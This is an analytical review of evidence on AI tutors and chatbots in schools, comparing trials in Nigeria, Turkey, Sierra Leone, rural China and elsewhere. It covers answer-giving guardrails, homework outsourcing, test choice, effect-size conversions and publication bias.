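*Putting AI to the Test* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports another null result from a setting with relatively few resources. The "AI" in the title is adaptive practice software, not a chatbot. It uses a student's earlier answers to choose later exercises, so the result is not evidence about conversations with a large language model. According to the trial's registration, *Adaptive versus Non-adaptive EdTech* (Loyalka, 2021), students used the software from April to June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

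The trial is still useful here because it had the kind of comparison groups that the African chatbot trials lacked. The researchers randomly assigned 315 classes from 105 rural primary schools, with 8,647 students in grades 4 to 6, to three groups of equal size. One group used the personalized software, another used software that was not personalized, and the third did other educational activities without the software.

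The personalized software did not significantly raise mathematics scores, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out more than a trivial benefit. The result was the same for easy and hard questions, and for students who started with low or high scores. Students in the middle third may have learned less with the personalized version than with the ordinary one.

The older trial of adaptive software in India found a large gain, but the students who used the software also got extra study time. In rural China, where the students without the software also did an educational activity, the software did not produce a similar gain, even though good teaching was lacking there. The contrast suggests that added study time, rather than personalization, may have produced much of the Indian gain, although the software and the schools also differed.

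The Chinese result also differs from the one in Taipei, where personalized practice did raise scores. If practice software helped more where students had less other help, the benefit should have been larger in rural China than in a rich city. But Taipei's students were older volunteers, and the personalized group practiced much longer. Better software might also explain the difference, since the Taipei algorithm used more information about each student's work.

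A newer trial in rural China does use a chatbot. Chen (2026), in *Learning with Machines*, describes daily two-hour sessions in which ninth graders at eight middle schools worked on tablets with the Chinese chatbot Doubao. Each session began with a short test, followed by feedback and practice at the student's level. If these sessions were added to lessons that both groups attended, even a big gain would be weak evidence that Doubao helped, because the extra two hours of study a day could explain it.

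### Country is tangled with everything else

People most often contrast the trials in Nigeria and Turkey, which had much in common. Both used GPT-4 with teenagers at school, under a teacher's supervision. But the Nigerian students studied English and the Turkish students studied mathematics, and GPT-4 was probably much more reliable on school English than on the Turkish problems. The gain in Nigeria could be due to the subject, the extra hours or the lack of other help, and comparing the two trials can't separate these effects.

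The trials in Sierra Leone and Turkey both covered mathematics, but the students in Sierra Leone used Gemini models released about two years after GPT-4. The Ghanaian trial also covered mathematics and took place in the same year as the Turkish one, but its students were younger and mostly worked through prepared exercises.

The trials in richer and poorer countries also differed in students' age and in supervision. The trials at universities took place in the United States and Chile, both high-income countries. All three African trials had scheduled sessions with a teacher in the room. The African programs may have worked because of this supervision, and a school in Maryland or Tennessee that required every student to work with the tutor might get similar results. The Turkish trial fits this explanation less well, because its sessions were also supervised and GPT Tutor still produced no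 gain, but its control students had supervised practice too.

There are about ten trials, and they differ in at least six important ways, so several explanations fit the results about equally well. Another trial with a different country, tutor and test would do little to show which one is right.

Google and Fab AI's trials in Sierra Leone and India could allow a better comparison between countries, because teachers in both build their lessons around the same mode of Gemini. However, the team deliberately lets students use whichever version of Gemini is current, as an ordinary class would. If a later trial finds a larger effect, the reason could be the country or the newer model.

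Changing the control condition within one country avoids this problem. In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and colleagues compared the same practice program with and without an AI tutor, which isolates what AI adds to good practice. The most encouraging results on the delayed test came from combining the AI tutor with the mastery rule, but those gains were only marginally significant and appeared mostly on material the students had already practiced. A similar experiment in Benin City or Port Loko, with workbooks for the comparison group, would show whether the chatbot adds more where teachers are scarce.

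## Whether limits on answer-giving explain the results

Whether the tutor withheld answers explains the trials' results no better than country does. Gemini's Guided Learning mode in Sierra Leone, Khanmigo in Tennessee and GPT Tutor in Turkey all had guardrails, and their effects ranged from zero to about a quarter of an SD. Copilot in Nigeria had no guardrail beyond a prompt that students entered themselves, and those students gained 0.31 SD. The trials differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether guardrails matter. Experiments that change the limits on the AI but keep the students, material and test the same provide better evidence.

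Bastani and colleagues ran one such experiment in Turkey, where GPT Base lowered exam scores and GPT Tutor did not. But GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions, so its guardrail against giving answers may not explain the whole difference. Three university studies also compared freer and more limited use of the same AI. None simply blocked answers, and their results conflict.

### A ten-minute wait in Berlin

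In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) predicted that students would learn more if they had to read on their own before consulting a tutor. In a laboratory at the Technical University of Berlin, 334 students spent 25 minutes on seven pages of an economics textbook. They then answered 25 multiple-choice questions without the text or the tutor. One group had only the textbook pages. Another could also chat with a GPT-4 tutor the whole time, and a third could use the same tutor only after the first ten minutes.

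The prediction failed. Students who had the tutor from the start scored 0.34 SD higher than students who had only the text. Students who had to wait for the tutor scored 0.13 SD higher than the text-only group, which is not distinguishable from zero. The abstract describes the difference between the two tutor groups as significant, but its 95 percent range runs from about −0.01 to 0.42 SD, which includes zero. Making students wait probably didn't help them and may have lowered their scores.

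Students who had the tutor from the start read for almost six minutes before writing to it, so most didn't need a rule to make them read first. Those who had to wait for the tutor sent a burst of messages as soon as it appeared. Fischer and colleagues suspect that these students had accumulated questions while reading, whereas the others could clear up confusion as it arose.

A simpler explanation is that the delayed group had the tutor for only 15 of the 25 minutes. If the benefit grew in proportion to time, that group would have gained 60 percent of the other group's 0.34 SD, or about 0.20 SD, which is well within the uncertainty around its measured gain of 0.13 SD. But the delayed group sent slightly more messages in total (7.0 per student, compared with 6.1), which fits this explanation less well.

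The experiment limited when students could use the tutor, not what its answers could contain. The students also had no practice problems, so they couldn't use the tutor to do exercises for them. The result is evidence against the idea that consulting an AI early is harmful in itself, but it can't show what happens when a tutor gives students the answer to an exercise.

Some students may also benefit from a limit in ways the averages don't show. The tutor raised scores by 0.50 SD among students who said avoiding boredom during the experiment was less important to them, but had almost no effect among those who cared more about it. Fischer and colleagues call such subgroup results only suggestive, because the groups were small and the researchers tested several.

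### Advice that students can ignore

Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026), in *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, came closer to testing how students use a chatbot. They assigned 572 students to study a new topic by browsing the web, with an AI assistant, or with an AI assistant and guidance, and then gave everyone an exam without AI. According to Contractor and Reyes, the students were in Nottingham, the topic was the invented language Esperanto, and the guidance was only written advice.

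Contractor and Reyes found no overall effect of AI access. They estimated effects of 0.04 SD for ordinary access and −0.12 SD for guided access, both relative to browsing. If the three groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on the difference between these estimates is around 0.2 SD. The guidance could therefore have made no difference or done some harm, but it is unlikely to have helped much on average.

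Students with AI attempted fewer practice questions than those who browsed, yet did about as well on the exam, so conversations with the AI may have replaced some of the practice without much loss. Copying looks worse, since students who pasted more practice questions into the chatbot got through more of them but scored lower on the exam. This correlation doesn't show that copying lowered their scores, because students who found Esperanto hard may have both pasted more and learned less.

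Women with high grades seemed to gain most from guided access, and they also pasted questions least often. The effects for men and for students with low grades were weaker and sometimes negative. Written advice may help mainly the students who would have studied sensibly without it, although this subgroup result needs to be replicated.

In *Beyond Access*, Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026) gave students at the University of Tehran much more guidance. During a four-week summer course on probability and statistics, one group did its practice assignments without AI, and two groups used the same small OpenAI model on the same website. One of the two AI groups also got training with examples of good and bad prompts, followed by weekly reminders. Its students were told to ask for reasoning before answers, request one step at a time and check what the model wrote, but the software did not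 enforce these rules.

The training changed students' behavior somewhat. Raters who read the transcripts judged that guided students followed an average of 3.2 of the six rules, compared with 2.4 for students who had received no rules. Guided students also sent more messages, about 17 per practice session compared with 11.

It is unclear whether the guided students learned more. Amanlou and colleagues report a promising pattern of higher scores on quizzes taken without AI, but their analysis covers only 37 of the 50 students assigned to groups. They also assigned students by hand to balance earlier scores, rather than randomly. Before comparing scores, they moved two guided students who had ignored the rules into the unrestricted group, and two unrestricted students who had behaved like guided ones into the guided group.

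That last step can create a gap in scores even if guidance has no effect. Suppose two groups of 12 students both average 60 on a quiz. If two careless students who scored 40 move from the guided group to the unrestricted group, and two diligent students who scored 80 move the other way, the guided average rises to about 67 and the unrestricted average falls to about 53. Amanlou and colleagues recognize the problem and describe their results as associations. The study shows that training can get students to ask for steps, but it is very weak evidence that asking for steps raised their scores.

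In another small experiment, with 95 students, Contractor and Reyes report that guided use of AI raised scores by 0.86 SD and unguided use by 0.09 SD. With so few students, the size of the gap is very uncertain, and the much larger Nottingham experiment found no similar gap. "Guidance" can also mean anything from a paragraph of advice to a chatbot that refuses to give the answer, so there is no reason to expect every kind to have the same effect.

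### Open access for 35 minutes

Contractor and Reyes tested AI access with no limits. At Middlebury College in Vermont, 211 students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Half had ChatGPT open on the computer and could use it however they liked, while the other half could use the web but not AI. All of them then took a short test without help. A week later they took a longer test and wrote a new essay, again without help.

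The ChatGPT group scored 0.27 SD higher both on the immediate test and a week later, which is evidence that a chatbot without a guardrail does not always harm learning. Both 95 percent intervals run from just above zero to about 0.5 SD. Contractor and Reyes put the later gain at 5.1 percentage points, while another version of the paper gives 3.9.

Students who had been allowed to use AI were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain up to a third of the immediate gain. The later test is better evidence, both for this reason and because a week had passed.

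About two thirds of the students with access used ChatGPT, most often to explain concepts. Contractor and Reyes had a language model read the conversations and sort the users. In about half of cases ChatGPT worked with the student, and in about a third it mostly did the work, for example by drafting the essay. The rest were mixed or off the topic. Compared with the control group, the two main types of user scored as follows:

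| | ChatGPT worked with the student | ChatGPT did the work |
|---|---|---|
| First essay, with AI available | +0.05 SD | +0.54 SD |
| Essay a week later, without AI | +0.22 SD | +0.02 SD |
| First test, without AI | +0.44 SD | +0.33 SD |
| Test a week later, without AI | +0.29 SD | +0.19 SD |

The essay results fit the outsourcing explanation well. Students who let ChatGPT write their essays produced much better ones while they had access to it, but had no advantage a week later. The test scores fit less well, since even these students did no worse than the control group. The groups were also tiny, with roughly 35 students of the first type and 23 of the second, and students chose how to use ChatGPT. Chance could easily explain the difference between 0.29 and 0.19 SD.

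The laboratory setting also removed one of the main reasons for outsourcing, because students could not leave early if ChatGPT wrote the essay for them. Both groups spent about the same amount of time on the task, and the ChatGPT group shifted about 5 percent of its time from writing to reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes warn that their estimates describe learning in a fixed amount of time. Students who can stop when the assignment is done may learn less.

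### Homework in a Chinese county

Students doing homework at home can stop early, and in one Chinese county they did. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses 30 months of records on 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90 percent of the county's secondary students. The students submitted weekend homework through a website that recorded when they opened and returned each assignment, and they took monthly closed-book exams in every subject. In a June 2025 survey on whether and when they had started using generative AI, about 80 percent said they had, mostly with Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. These were ordinary products that students chose themselves, with no teacher's instructions in the prompt.

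The estimated effects on students who started using AI, as percentages of the average score among students who hadn't, were:

| | Effect |
|---|---|
| Homework scores, 6 to 10 months after starting | +18% |
| Monthly exam scores, 6 to 10 months after starting | −20% |
| High school entrance exam, at least two years after starting | −24% |
| College entrance exam, at least two years after starting | −18% |

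The average time on an assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45. As with GPT Base in Turkey, students did better with assistance and worse without it, but here the pattern held over years and in every subject.

Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so Strömberg and colleagues relied on difference-in-differences, the method that Li and colleagues used to compare university classes with their own past. Here it compares changes in students' scores. Suppose the average score is 100 and one group of students starts using AI in March:

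| | February | Eight months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started in March | 102 | 81 | −21 |
| Never used AI | 100 | 99 | −1 |

The estimated effect is −21 − (−1) = −20. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a hard exam, cancels out. Strömberg and colleagues made this calculation for each starting month and averaged the results. They compared adopters only with students who never adopted AI, because the scores of students who had adopted it earlier might still have been falling.

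### What could bias the estimate

The method assumes parallel trends, which means that without AI, the scores of the students who started using it would have changed by the same amount as everyone else's. In the example, if the March group would have dropped by 6 points anyway, the true effect of AI is −15, not −20.

Trends before adoption support the assumption. For the ten months before students started using AI, their scores moved almost exactly in line with those of students who never did, and the levels differed by only about 0.2 percent. But this can't rule out the effect of something else that happened at the same time as adoption. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes gives the example of parents who leave to work in another city. Their child might turn to a chatbot for help and also do worse at school because the parents are gone.

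Strömberg and colleagues reply that large drops are extremely rare among students who don't use AI. Only five of them had their average score fall by more than 20 percent over six months. Few students used AI in 2022 and 2023, so if family trouble, illness or a new smartphone often caused drops this large, many non-users should have had them in those years. This is a strong reply to the claim that such events explain the whole effect, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution. Demombynes thinks any such contribution was probably very minor, but notes that the true loss could be somewhat smaller than the estimate.

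The starting dates are less reliable, because students reported them from memory, sometimes more than two years later. Teachers told students to look up when they had registered for each app, but nobody knows how many did. A student whose grades had fallen might blame AI and date the start of use to just before the fall, which would exaggerate the loss. The survey link also came from teachers, so some students who used AI may have claimed they never had. This would put them in the comparison group and make the loss look too small.

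Strömberg and colleagues also checked whether AI users had affected the other students, for example by leading teachers to write easier exams. Scores on exams shared by the whole county fell by a similar amount, about 23 percent, and non-users did no worse in classes where more students used AI.

The size of the loss remains hard to believe. Strömberg and colleagues express the 20 percent fall as 1.4 SD, which would take a student from the middle of the class to around the 8th percentile. The SD figure is this large partly because averaging many subjects shrinks the SD, but the loss in mathematics alone was still 0.84 SD. They point out that their percentage is close to the 17 percent in Turkey, but in SDs the loss they found in mathematics is more than four times as large as the Turkish one.

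The loss is also out of proportion to the homework time saved, which came to less than three hours of a 42- to 44-hour study week. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that these students also outsourced smaller weekday assignments, and that skipping practice made later lessons harder to follow. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not measure either.

The entrance exam figures need more caution than the monthly ones. Across all AI users in 2025, the estimated loss was about 7 percent on both exams. The losses of 18 and 24 percent apply only to students who had started using AI at least two years earlier, when few students did and Chinese chatbots were new. Each student took these exams only once or twice, so there was no way to check whether the scores of users and non-users had followed parallel trends before the users started.

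The loss five months after starting also shrank over the period, from around 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent in June 2025. It shrank among the earliest users too, so a change in who was using AI doesn't explain it. Students or teachers may have been adapting. The evidence for the direction of the effect is convincing, but the 20 percent figure isn't a reliable basis for predicting the size of the loss for today's students.

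### Did outsourcing cause the loss?

Strömberg and colleagues could not see what students typed, so they inferred outsourcing from homework times. Students without AI almost always needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81 percent finished in less than 50 minutes, with high homework scores and very low exam scores. The other 19 percent took about as long as non-users. Their exam scores were about the same as those of non-users who spent the same time, but their homework scores were higher, which suggests that they did use AI for the work.

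This is good evidence that having a chatbot did not by itself lower scores. The students who kept working had not been unusually strong before they started using AI. But they may have been more motivated or had stricter parents, so making every student spend an hour on homework would not necessarily produce the same results. Strömberg and colleagues say that the link between homework time and exam scores is not causal.

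Students who reported more AI use also lost more. The estimated loss was 5 percent for those who used it up to an hour a week and 30 percent for those who used it five hours or more. Again, students who were losing interest in school might have used it most.

The newsletter essay *the 50 percent problem* rejects any hopeful interpretation of the results for students who kept up their homework time. It quotes an email from Strömberg saying that only 20 AI users ever spent 75 minutes on homework, each in a single month. That is a fair reason to ignore the high exam scores at the far end of the chart, but the group who spent 50 to 65 minutes was much larger, and they did as well as non-users.

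In the paper, half of the AI users with more than five months of experience had fully outsourced their homework. The essay also misreports this figure, applying it to all students. Since about a fifth of students had never used AI and many others had only just started, the share of all students must have been below about 40 percent. The essay correctly says that even the diligent AI users showed no clear gain on exams, a result enthusiasts tend to leave out.

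### Losses without a guardrail, and gains without one

Limits on answer-giving are not necessary for learning. Students at Middlebury and in Berlin learned more with chatbots that answered freely. In Gallegos's trial in Chile, emailed prompts raised exam grades even though students could delete the prompts whenever they wanted the answer.

The gains and losses without guardrails make more sense in light of what the AI could do for the student:

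| | Work the AI could take over | Reward for letting it | Later result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, GPT Base | The practice problems | Higher marks | −0.19 SD |
| China | The homework | Higher marks and free time | −0.84 SD in mathematics |
| Middlebury | The essay | A better essay, but no free time | +0.27 SD |
| Berlin, tutor from the start | Little, since the task was to read | None | +0.34 SD |

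In Turkey and China, students prepared for the exam mainly by solving problems, and the chatbot could solve them instead. At Middlebury, a student who had ChatGPT draft the essay still had half an hour to prepare for a test. Contractor and Reyes see a similar pattern in 13 randomized experiments, where losses often occurred when AI could do the practice for the learner. Four cases that differ in age, subject and test can't prove that this is the reason, and the Chinese one wasn't randomized. But whether AI could replace the practice explains why some effects were positive and others negative better than guardrails do, since none of the four cases had a guardrail.

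It also suggests that a guardrail should matter when students learn by doing an exercise that the AI could do for them. The trial in Turkey is the only one here that tested a guardrail under those conditions, and the guardrail prevented most or all of the harm.

### Why a guardrail is not enough

Limiting answers prevented harm in Turkey but did not raise scores, and the Chinese students who used AI and kept up their homework time only matched non-users. A tutor that makes students do the exercise preserves the practice they would have had without it. To raise scores further, it has to teach them something they would not learn from the exercise or the textbook.

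In a course on mathematical proof, an AI tutor also raised homework scores but not midterm scores. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) describes an experiment in which one randomly chosen group of students got the tutor, GPTutor, earlier than the other. While only the early group had the tutor, it scored 2.7 points higher on homework, after adjusting for earlier homework scores. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the early group averaged 70.0 on the next midterm and the other group 71.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only two assignments were completed while the early group alone had the tutor, so a small effect on learning would have been hard to detect.

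Students can also ignore a tutor that limits the answers it gives, as most did with Khanmigo in Tennessee. They then don't copy from it, but they don't learn from it either.

Students at home can also get around a tutor that replies with a question by pasting the problem into Doubao or ChatGPT, which can solve it in seconds. This was not possible in the supervised Turkish sessions, where GPT Tutor was the only AI its students could use. The guardrail would still appear to work in the home tutor's logs, where requests for answers might fall as the students who wanted answers went elsewhere. A fall in requests is therefore a good sign in a supervised classroom but ambiguous in homework software.

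Teachers can do some of what a guardrail does. In Nigeria, Copilot would have given students the answers, but a teacher walked around the room and students had a lesson guide that set out what to ask. Supervision may also explain part of the difference between age groups in China, where monthly exam scores fell by 17 percent among upper secondary students and 24 percent among younger ones. Teachers told Strömberg and colleagues that the older students had more supervised coursework and were more restrained in using AI. The older students also faced the college entrance exam, which may have given them a stronger reason to do the work themselves.

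Schools can get some of the protection that limits on answer-giving provide by changing the assignment. If homework counts for little and a short closed-book quiz follows, copying does almost nothing for a student's grade. In the Turkish trial, practice counted toward grades, and no trial has yet tested whether a plain chatbot does less harm when practice doesn't count.

The most useful missing experiment would randomly assign students to a plain chatbot, a hint-giving tutor or no school chatbot for a term of ordinary homework at home, let them keep their phones, and test them in class without AI. The setting matters because students at home could use any free chatbot on their phones instead of the tutor, whereas in Turkey the only alternatives to GPT Tutor were a textbook and a chatbot that other students were using.

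## How tests, timing and units change the reported effect

The trials also measured learning in very different ways, which could explain part of the spread in their results. The ten main trials used these measures:

| Trial | Who set the test | Match with what the tutor covered | When students took it | AI allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | The research team and the school | Very close, since each problem resembled a practice problem | Right after practice | No |
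| Nigeria, final test | Experts working for the program | Close, plus questions on AI and digital skills | Within a day of the last session | No |
| Nigeria, school exam | The schools | Partial, since it covered much more than the sessions | A day after the last session | No |
| Ghana | Unclear, but the developer's staff entered the results | Partial, with numeracy and algebra from grades 3 to 5 | At the end of the program | No |
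| Sierra Leone | A company that Google and Fab AI hired | Half close, half broader | At the end of the program | No |
| Tennessee | An existing standardized exam | Broad, but earlier scores determined the exercises | Every term during the program | No |
| Maryland | Each instructor | The whole course | Throughout the semester | Partly, depending on the instructor |
| Chile | The course's teachers | The course syllabus | Shortly after the emails | No |
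| Harvard | The research team | Very close, covering one lesson | Right after the lesson | No |
| England | Eedi, the website's developer | The next topic, not the one tutored | The same day | No |
| Taipei | The course team | Close, covering five months of work | At the end of the course | No |

Only Tennessee used a standardized exam as its main outcome. None of the teams stopped the tutoring and tested students again a month later.

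### Narrow tests and broad ones

Students gain most on questions close to what they practiced. Suppose a tutor teaches only fractions, and its students gain 4 points on a test made up entirely of fractions questions. They would gain 2 points if half the questions were about fractions, and 0.4 points if a tenth were. If the standard deviation (SD) is 10 points on every version, the effect is 0.4, 0.2 or 0.04 SD, although the students learned the same amount.

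De Simone and colleagues estimated effects for each of the three parts of the final test in Nigeria: 0.24 SD on English, 0.31 SD on knowledge of AI and 0.14 SD on digital skills. Teachers had spent the first session introducing Copilot and its risks, such as false statements and bias. The control students had no such lesson, so the AI questions partly measured whether students had attended it. For a school that wants to improve students' English, the relevant results are the 0.24 SD, which the team calls its main outcome, and the 0.21 SD on the regular school exam. The better-known figure, also 0.31 SD, is for the whole test.

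It may seem odd that the effect on the whole test is as large as the effect on its best part. This can happen because good and bad luck on different parts partly cancel out, so total scores vary less and the gain is a larger share of the SD. If a program raises scores by 0.24 SD on each of two equal parts, and the correlation between the parts is 0.5, the effect on the total is

0.24 ÷ √((1 + 0.5) ÷ 2) ≈ 0.28 SD

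The reported effect also depends on how the test is scored. The 0.31 SD estimate weights each question by how difficult the test's designers expected it to be. When the team instead used item response theory, which infers each question's difficulty from students' answers, the effect was 0.26 SD.

In Sierra Leone, Google and Fab AI hired Oxford MeasurEd, a testing company, to write the mathematics test and score it without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Half of the questions covered material taught during the trial, and the rest covered broader parts of the curriculum and basics from earlier grades. Scores are harder to raise on a test this broad than on one that covers only the lessons, so the 0.258 SD gain deserves more weight than the same gain on a narrow test.

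*Teaching with Gemini* gives one score for the whole test, so readers can't tell which half improved. If students gained nothing on the broader half, the effect on the other half would have been a little under 0.5 SD. The team had planned to report five areas of mathematics separately but didn't, because each area had too few questions for stable scores.

Two broad tests can also give different results. In Stanford's November 2026 review of the evidence, Walker, Fesler and colleagues summarize a study of 2,771 American sixth graders, some of whom used Coursemojo, an AI program for reading and writing. Students who used it scored 10.5 points higher than the others on the Texas state reading test, but the two groups' scores did not differ significantly on MAP, the type of exam used in Tennessee. The study was not randomized, and the MAP result does not rule out a gain. Still, a company could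 give a very different impression of the program depending on which test it reported.

Question format may also matter. In *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?*, Evans and Yuan (2020) reviewed 234 studies from low- and middle-income countries and found effects about twice as large on multiple-choice tests as on tests with open-ended questions. The Nigerian test was multiple choice. In Chile, however, guidance on using AI helped only on the open-response part of the exam.

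Few studies in this field use standardized tests. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights*, a commentary on how researchers measure outcomes, examined the studies behind two large meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies. Only 12 percent of those studies used standardized achievement tests.

### How soon the test comes

Students forget, so a test on the last day of a program usually shows a larger gain than a test a few months later would. The Shanker Institute's *Interpreting Effect Sizes In Education Research* notes that education programs tend to show larger effects when outcomes directly measure what was taught and are measured soon after the program ends. The gains in Nigeria and at Harvard were both measured this way.

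Testing students later can also reveal a loss. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment in which 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation, some with ChatGPT and some with ordinary study materials. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group scored lower. That group had also reported preparing for 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 for the others, so shorter study time could explain the result even if ChatGPT's explanations were good. Among the Chinese students who used AI for homework, exam losses built up over months, and a trial of one or two sessions would have missed most of them.

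Walker and colleagues cite American studies in which students who had used AI were still ahead three days to a week later. They found no evidence on whether these gains last much longer.

### Course grades

A course grade matters more to most students than a score on a researcher's test. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* counts grades among real-life outcomes, which only 10 percent of the studies measured. Its general advice is to give more weight to outcomes further removed from the program.

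In a trial of an AI assistant, however, a grade can mix assisted and unassisted performance. Suppose homework counts for 40 percent of the grade and a supervised exam for 60 percent. If the assistant raises homework marks by 10 points and lowers exam marks by 5, the final grade changes by

0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = +1 point

When students use an AI assistant on graded homework, their grades can rise even though they learned less. At Maryland, homework marks were no higher with the assistant, so they did not hide a loss in learning. But differences in grading between instructors could have produced much of the reported drop.

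Records from ALEKS, a mathematics practice platform, show why supervision matters. Walker and colleagues summarize an analysis of 3.2 million answers from American students in grade 5 through college. After ChatGPT's release, older students working unsupervised spent less time on text problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. On later supervised questions testing what students remembered, the odds of a correct answer fell by about 25 percent for text problems relative to graph problems. That would lower a 70 percent chance of a correct answer to about 64 percent. The records did not identify who used ChatGPT, but the pattern fits well with students having it do their work, and unsupervised scores would not have revealed this.

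### Percentages and standard deviations

The Turkish loss of 17 percent and the Nigerian gain of 0.31 SD have different denominators. The 17 percent is 5.4 marks divided by the control group's average, which was only 32.1 because the exam was hard. If the control students had averaged 70, the same 5.4 marks would have been a loss of about 8 percent.

An effect in standard deviations (SD) is the difference in scores divided by their spread. Contractor and Reyes's 0.19 SD implies a spread of about 28 marks. With that spread, the 3.5-mark loss in the Turkish team's preregistered analysis is about 0.12 SD. Measured in SD, the loss in Turkey is somewhat smaller than the 0.24 SD gain in English in Nigeria, although "17 percent" sounds much larger.

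Even effects measured in SDs are only roughly comparable. Evans and Yuan caution that an SD varies with the students and the type of test. In Tennessee, the second-year effect was 0.084 or 0.116 SD, depending on whether the researchers used the spread of scores among all students or only among those in remedial sessions. In Sierra Leone, the SD of starting scores within each group was only about 0.85 of the unit the team calls one SD, probably because that unit also reflects the final scores. Dividing by the SD of starting scores would raise the reported effect from 0.258 to about 0.30.

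Judging whether an effect is large requires comparing it with the effects of other programs. According to the Center for Global Development, the education researcher Matthew Kraft used trials in high-income countries to propose calling effects below 0.05 SD small and those above 0.20 SD large. By that standard, the effects in Tennessee and Taipei and the loss in Turkey are all medium.

Trials with fewer students also tend to report larger effects. In Evans and Yuan's review, the median was 0.23 SD in randomized trials with up to 732 students and 0.06 SD in those with more than 4,974. The main Nigerian estimate used 654 students, so an English effect of 0.24 SD is about average for a trial of that size. De Simone and colleagues rank their results more favorably, above 80 percent of trials with 500 to 1,000 participants.

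### Years of schooling

Since few people know what an SD is, researchers often convert effects into years or months of schooling. *Teaching with Gemini* converts 0.258 SD into 1.2 to 1.7 years of learning. In Arizona, students who solved at least two Goblins problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who used the website less or not at all. Accelerate converted this difference into about three months, as Barshay reports. At the Arizona rate, the gain in Sierra Leone would be

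0.258 ÷ 0.11 × 3 ≈ 7 months

Baird and Pane (2019), in *Translating Standardized Effects of Education Programs Into More Interpretable Metrics*, give an example with another rate, in which 0.13 SD equals 0.22 years. The table applies all three rates to four of the effects, in months of schooling, with nine months to a school year:

| | Rate used for Sierra Leone | Arizona rate | Baird and Pane's example |
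|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 0.258 SD | 11 to 15 | 7 | 4 |
| Nigeria, English, 0.238 SD | 10 to 14 | 6 | 4 |
| Arizona, 0.11 SD | 5 to 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Tennessee, second year, 0.084 SD | 4 to 5 | 2 | 1 |

The gain in Sierra Leone could therefore be anything from 4 to 15 months, depending only on the conversion.

*Teaching with Gemini* cites the journal version of Evans and Yuan's review, published in 2022, for its rate. That paper is about the typical size of effects and refers readers to the pair's earlier work for learning per school year. The numbers match the earlier work, in which Evans and Yuan (2019), in *Equivalent Years of Schooling*, estimated that students in low- and middle-income countries gain 0.15 to 0.21 SD in literacy per year:

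0.258 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 1.2 years
0.258 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 1.7 years

Evans and Yuan used reading tests that surveys had given to adults in five countries, because they found no test that followed students in many countries from grade to grade on a single scale. One of their methods took the average difference in scores between adults whose schooling differed by one year, up to grade 12. The other adjusted for age and gender and used the estimated gain at grade 6. Both methods compare different people, and Evans and Yuan write that they aim to describe potential gains, not to make a strict causal claim.

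Using this rate in Port Loko means assuming that a year of school adds as many SDs to a 13-year-old's mathematics score as to an adult's reading score. But adults of all ages and levels of schooling probably vary much more than students in two neighboring grades. If the students' SD were half the adults', 0.258 SD among students would be only 0.129 SD among adults, or about 0.6 to 0.9 years of school.

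Timing is also a problem, because most of the adults had left school long before the survey, so their scores reflect what they still remembered, while the students took their test as soon as the program ended. Both problems make the conversion overstate how many years of schooling the program's effect is worth. A bias in the other direction is also likely, because people who stay in school longer may have been better readers anyway, which makes each year of schooling seem to teach more than it did.

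The trial shows how unstable such rates can be. Oxford MeasurEd put the first and last tests on a common scale, and control students' scores rose by only 0.007 SD between them, with a standard error of about 0.09. Dividing the Gemini effect by that gain would give an absurd 37 terms of schooling. Effects converted to years of schooling sound so impressive partly because even a modest gain equals a lot of schooling where students learn little in an ordinary year.

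De Simone and colleagues also made a rough estimate of the program's financial benefits, which the trial did not measure. They estimate that the gain in English would raise a student's wages by 14 percent, or $392 to $630 a year. Over a 40-year career, that would be worth $7,767 to $12,517 today, or 161 to 260 times the program's cost of $48 per student. This assumes that the gains from twelve sessions, measured within a day of the last one, last until retirement. The team had no data on how much better skills raise wages in Nigeria, so it used data from Kenya.

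### Developers as researchers

People who built the tutors worked on several of these trials. Google employees worked on the trials in Sierra Leone and England, both of which used Google's models. Two of the four researchers in Ghana worked for Rising Academies, and Kestin tested his own chatbot in his Harvard course.

Developers can get a flattering result without falsifying anything if they choose a test that suits the product, give schools more support than they would normally have, or emphasize the most favorable of several estimates. The Sierra Leone team protected itself well against the first risk by hiring Oxford MeasurEd, and another outside firm, Laterite, collected the data. It did less about the other two risks. Every school had a full-time monitor, and the summary left out the planned estimate that was not statistically significant.

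Trials can still report poor results when a tutor's developers are involved. Bastani and colleagues built GPT Tutor and reported no gain from it, and Maryland's provost co-wrote a paper reporting that the university's own assistant did harm. No two of these trials tested the same tutor with and without its developer's involvement, so nobody can say how much that involvement changed the results.

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the results, limits their choice of estimates. It works only if readers compare the plan with the paper. In Turkey, the registered analysis gave a loss of 11 percent, but the better-known figure is 17 percent. *Teaching with Gemini* lists some changes from its plan, including dropping the analysis of the five areas of mathematics.

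Registration also makes it harder to hide a disappointing trial. Google's team has said it will publish a short report on each trial as its series proceeds. The two trials in India are already on the public registry, so a missing report would be easy to notice.

### Selective publication

If disappointing results stay unpublished, the average published effect will be too high. Suppose many teams test tutors whose true effect is 0.1 SD, in trials with a standard error of 0.15 SD. About one trial in ten will produce an estimate above about 0.29 SD, the threshold for a positive and statistically significant result. If journals published only those trials, the average published effect would be about 0.36 SD, more than three times the true effect.

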